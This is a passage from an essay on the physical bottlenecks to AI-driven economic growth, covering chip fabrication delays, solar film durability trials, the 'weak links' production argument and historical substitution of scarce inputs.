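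Epoch AI is unsure that a lack of workers is the main obstacle, and points out that hardly anyone has estimated how hard particular technologies are to develop. Its examples of successful foresight show that a working machine can come long after a sound idea. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, and the first rocket did so 41 years later. Few people worked on rockets for most of that time, so the delay is weak evidence about what millions of AI engineers could do.

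In *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, an engineer at a Samsung chip plant argues that there is a limit to how much the delays can be shortened. Making a batch of chips involves thousands of steps and can take months. Some faults appear only when the plant runs at full volume, so its engineers have to make real chips, find the faults and try again. This usually takes one to two years for the most advanced chips. New equipment also has to run for weeks or months to reveal faults that develop slowly. The engineer concludes that AI doing all office work at ten times human speed, even with humanoid robots, would raise the growth of advanced chip production only from 14% a year to about 17 or 18%.

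The engineer knows these obstacles first-hand but calls the growth estimate a guess. It seems too low for a robot economy, because the essay considers robots mainly as technicians in existing chip plants and doesn't consider them also building many more plants and supplier factories. A five-month assembly time delays the first extra machine by five months, but a company with ten times as many assembly halls can still make ten times as many machines.

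The essay also lists evidence that would change its conclusion. One example is concrete that reaches full strength in hours instead of weeks. Road and runway crews already use special cements that can carry traffic within hours, so the minimum wait for concrete to harden is shorter than it seems. Another example is a threefold rise within two years in the output of the machines that print the finest chip patterns, but nothing close to that has happened.

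Durability trials are a smaller obstacle for solar film than for chips. A panel that has to last only a year needs a trial of at most a year, and heat and strong light can shorten the trial by speeding up ageing. Early failures also matter less when growth is rapid. If the system doubled every 16 days and the film lasted only two months, replacing it would add just 8% to the demand for new film. Durability would matter much more if the system doubled only once a year, because the same film would have to be replaced several times between doublings.

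A reasonable guess, though without a close precedent, is six months of laboratory work, then six to twelve months to build a first factory and fix its problems while outdoor trials continue. If the work began in mid-2028, when the AI in *AI 2027* is already far more capable than the best human engineers, mass production might start between mid-2029 and the end of that year. Until then, zones would have to rely on fossil fuels and ordinary panels.

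### Does the slowest input set the pace?

A small example puts numbers on the "weak links" argument of Jones and Tonetti. Suppose production needs two equally important tasks, and extra work on one can only partly make up for a lack of the other. If economists' usual measure of how easily tasks replace each other is one-half, output is

1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ a + 0.5 ÷ b),

where a and b measure how well the economy does each task. Making machines a hundred times better at the first task, with no change in the second, doesn't even double output.

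In their model, human labour is the slow input. They estimate that, on individual tasks, the productivity of machines has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than that of workers. Full automation would remove that weak link, but physical processes could become the next one. If an American power line takes six and a half years to permit and 22 months to build, eliminating the permitting time makes the whole project four and a half times faster. After that, better planning can shorten the project only by speeding up construction.

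The usual reply is that industries find ways to use less of whatever is scarce. *Explosive growth from substitution* gives the Industrial Revolution as an example. After 1750, population, wages and capital grew quickly. If the economy had still depended on farmland for energy, land would have become very scarce and rents would have soared. Rents actually stayed almost flat, and the essay attributes this to coal and steam power replacing energy that had come from the land.

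That change took generations, though, and an economy that doubles every year needs substitutes much sooner. Aluminium wiring is ready now, and factories could return to some older production methods as soon as they had enough robots. Solar film might be ready in a year or two. Steel has no such substitute, so even a very good planner would have to open iron mines quickly.
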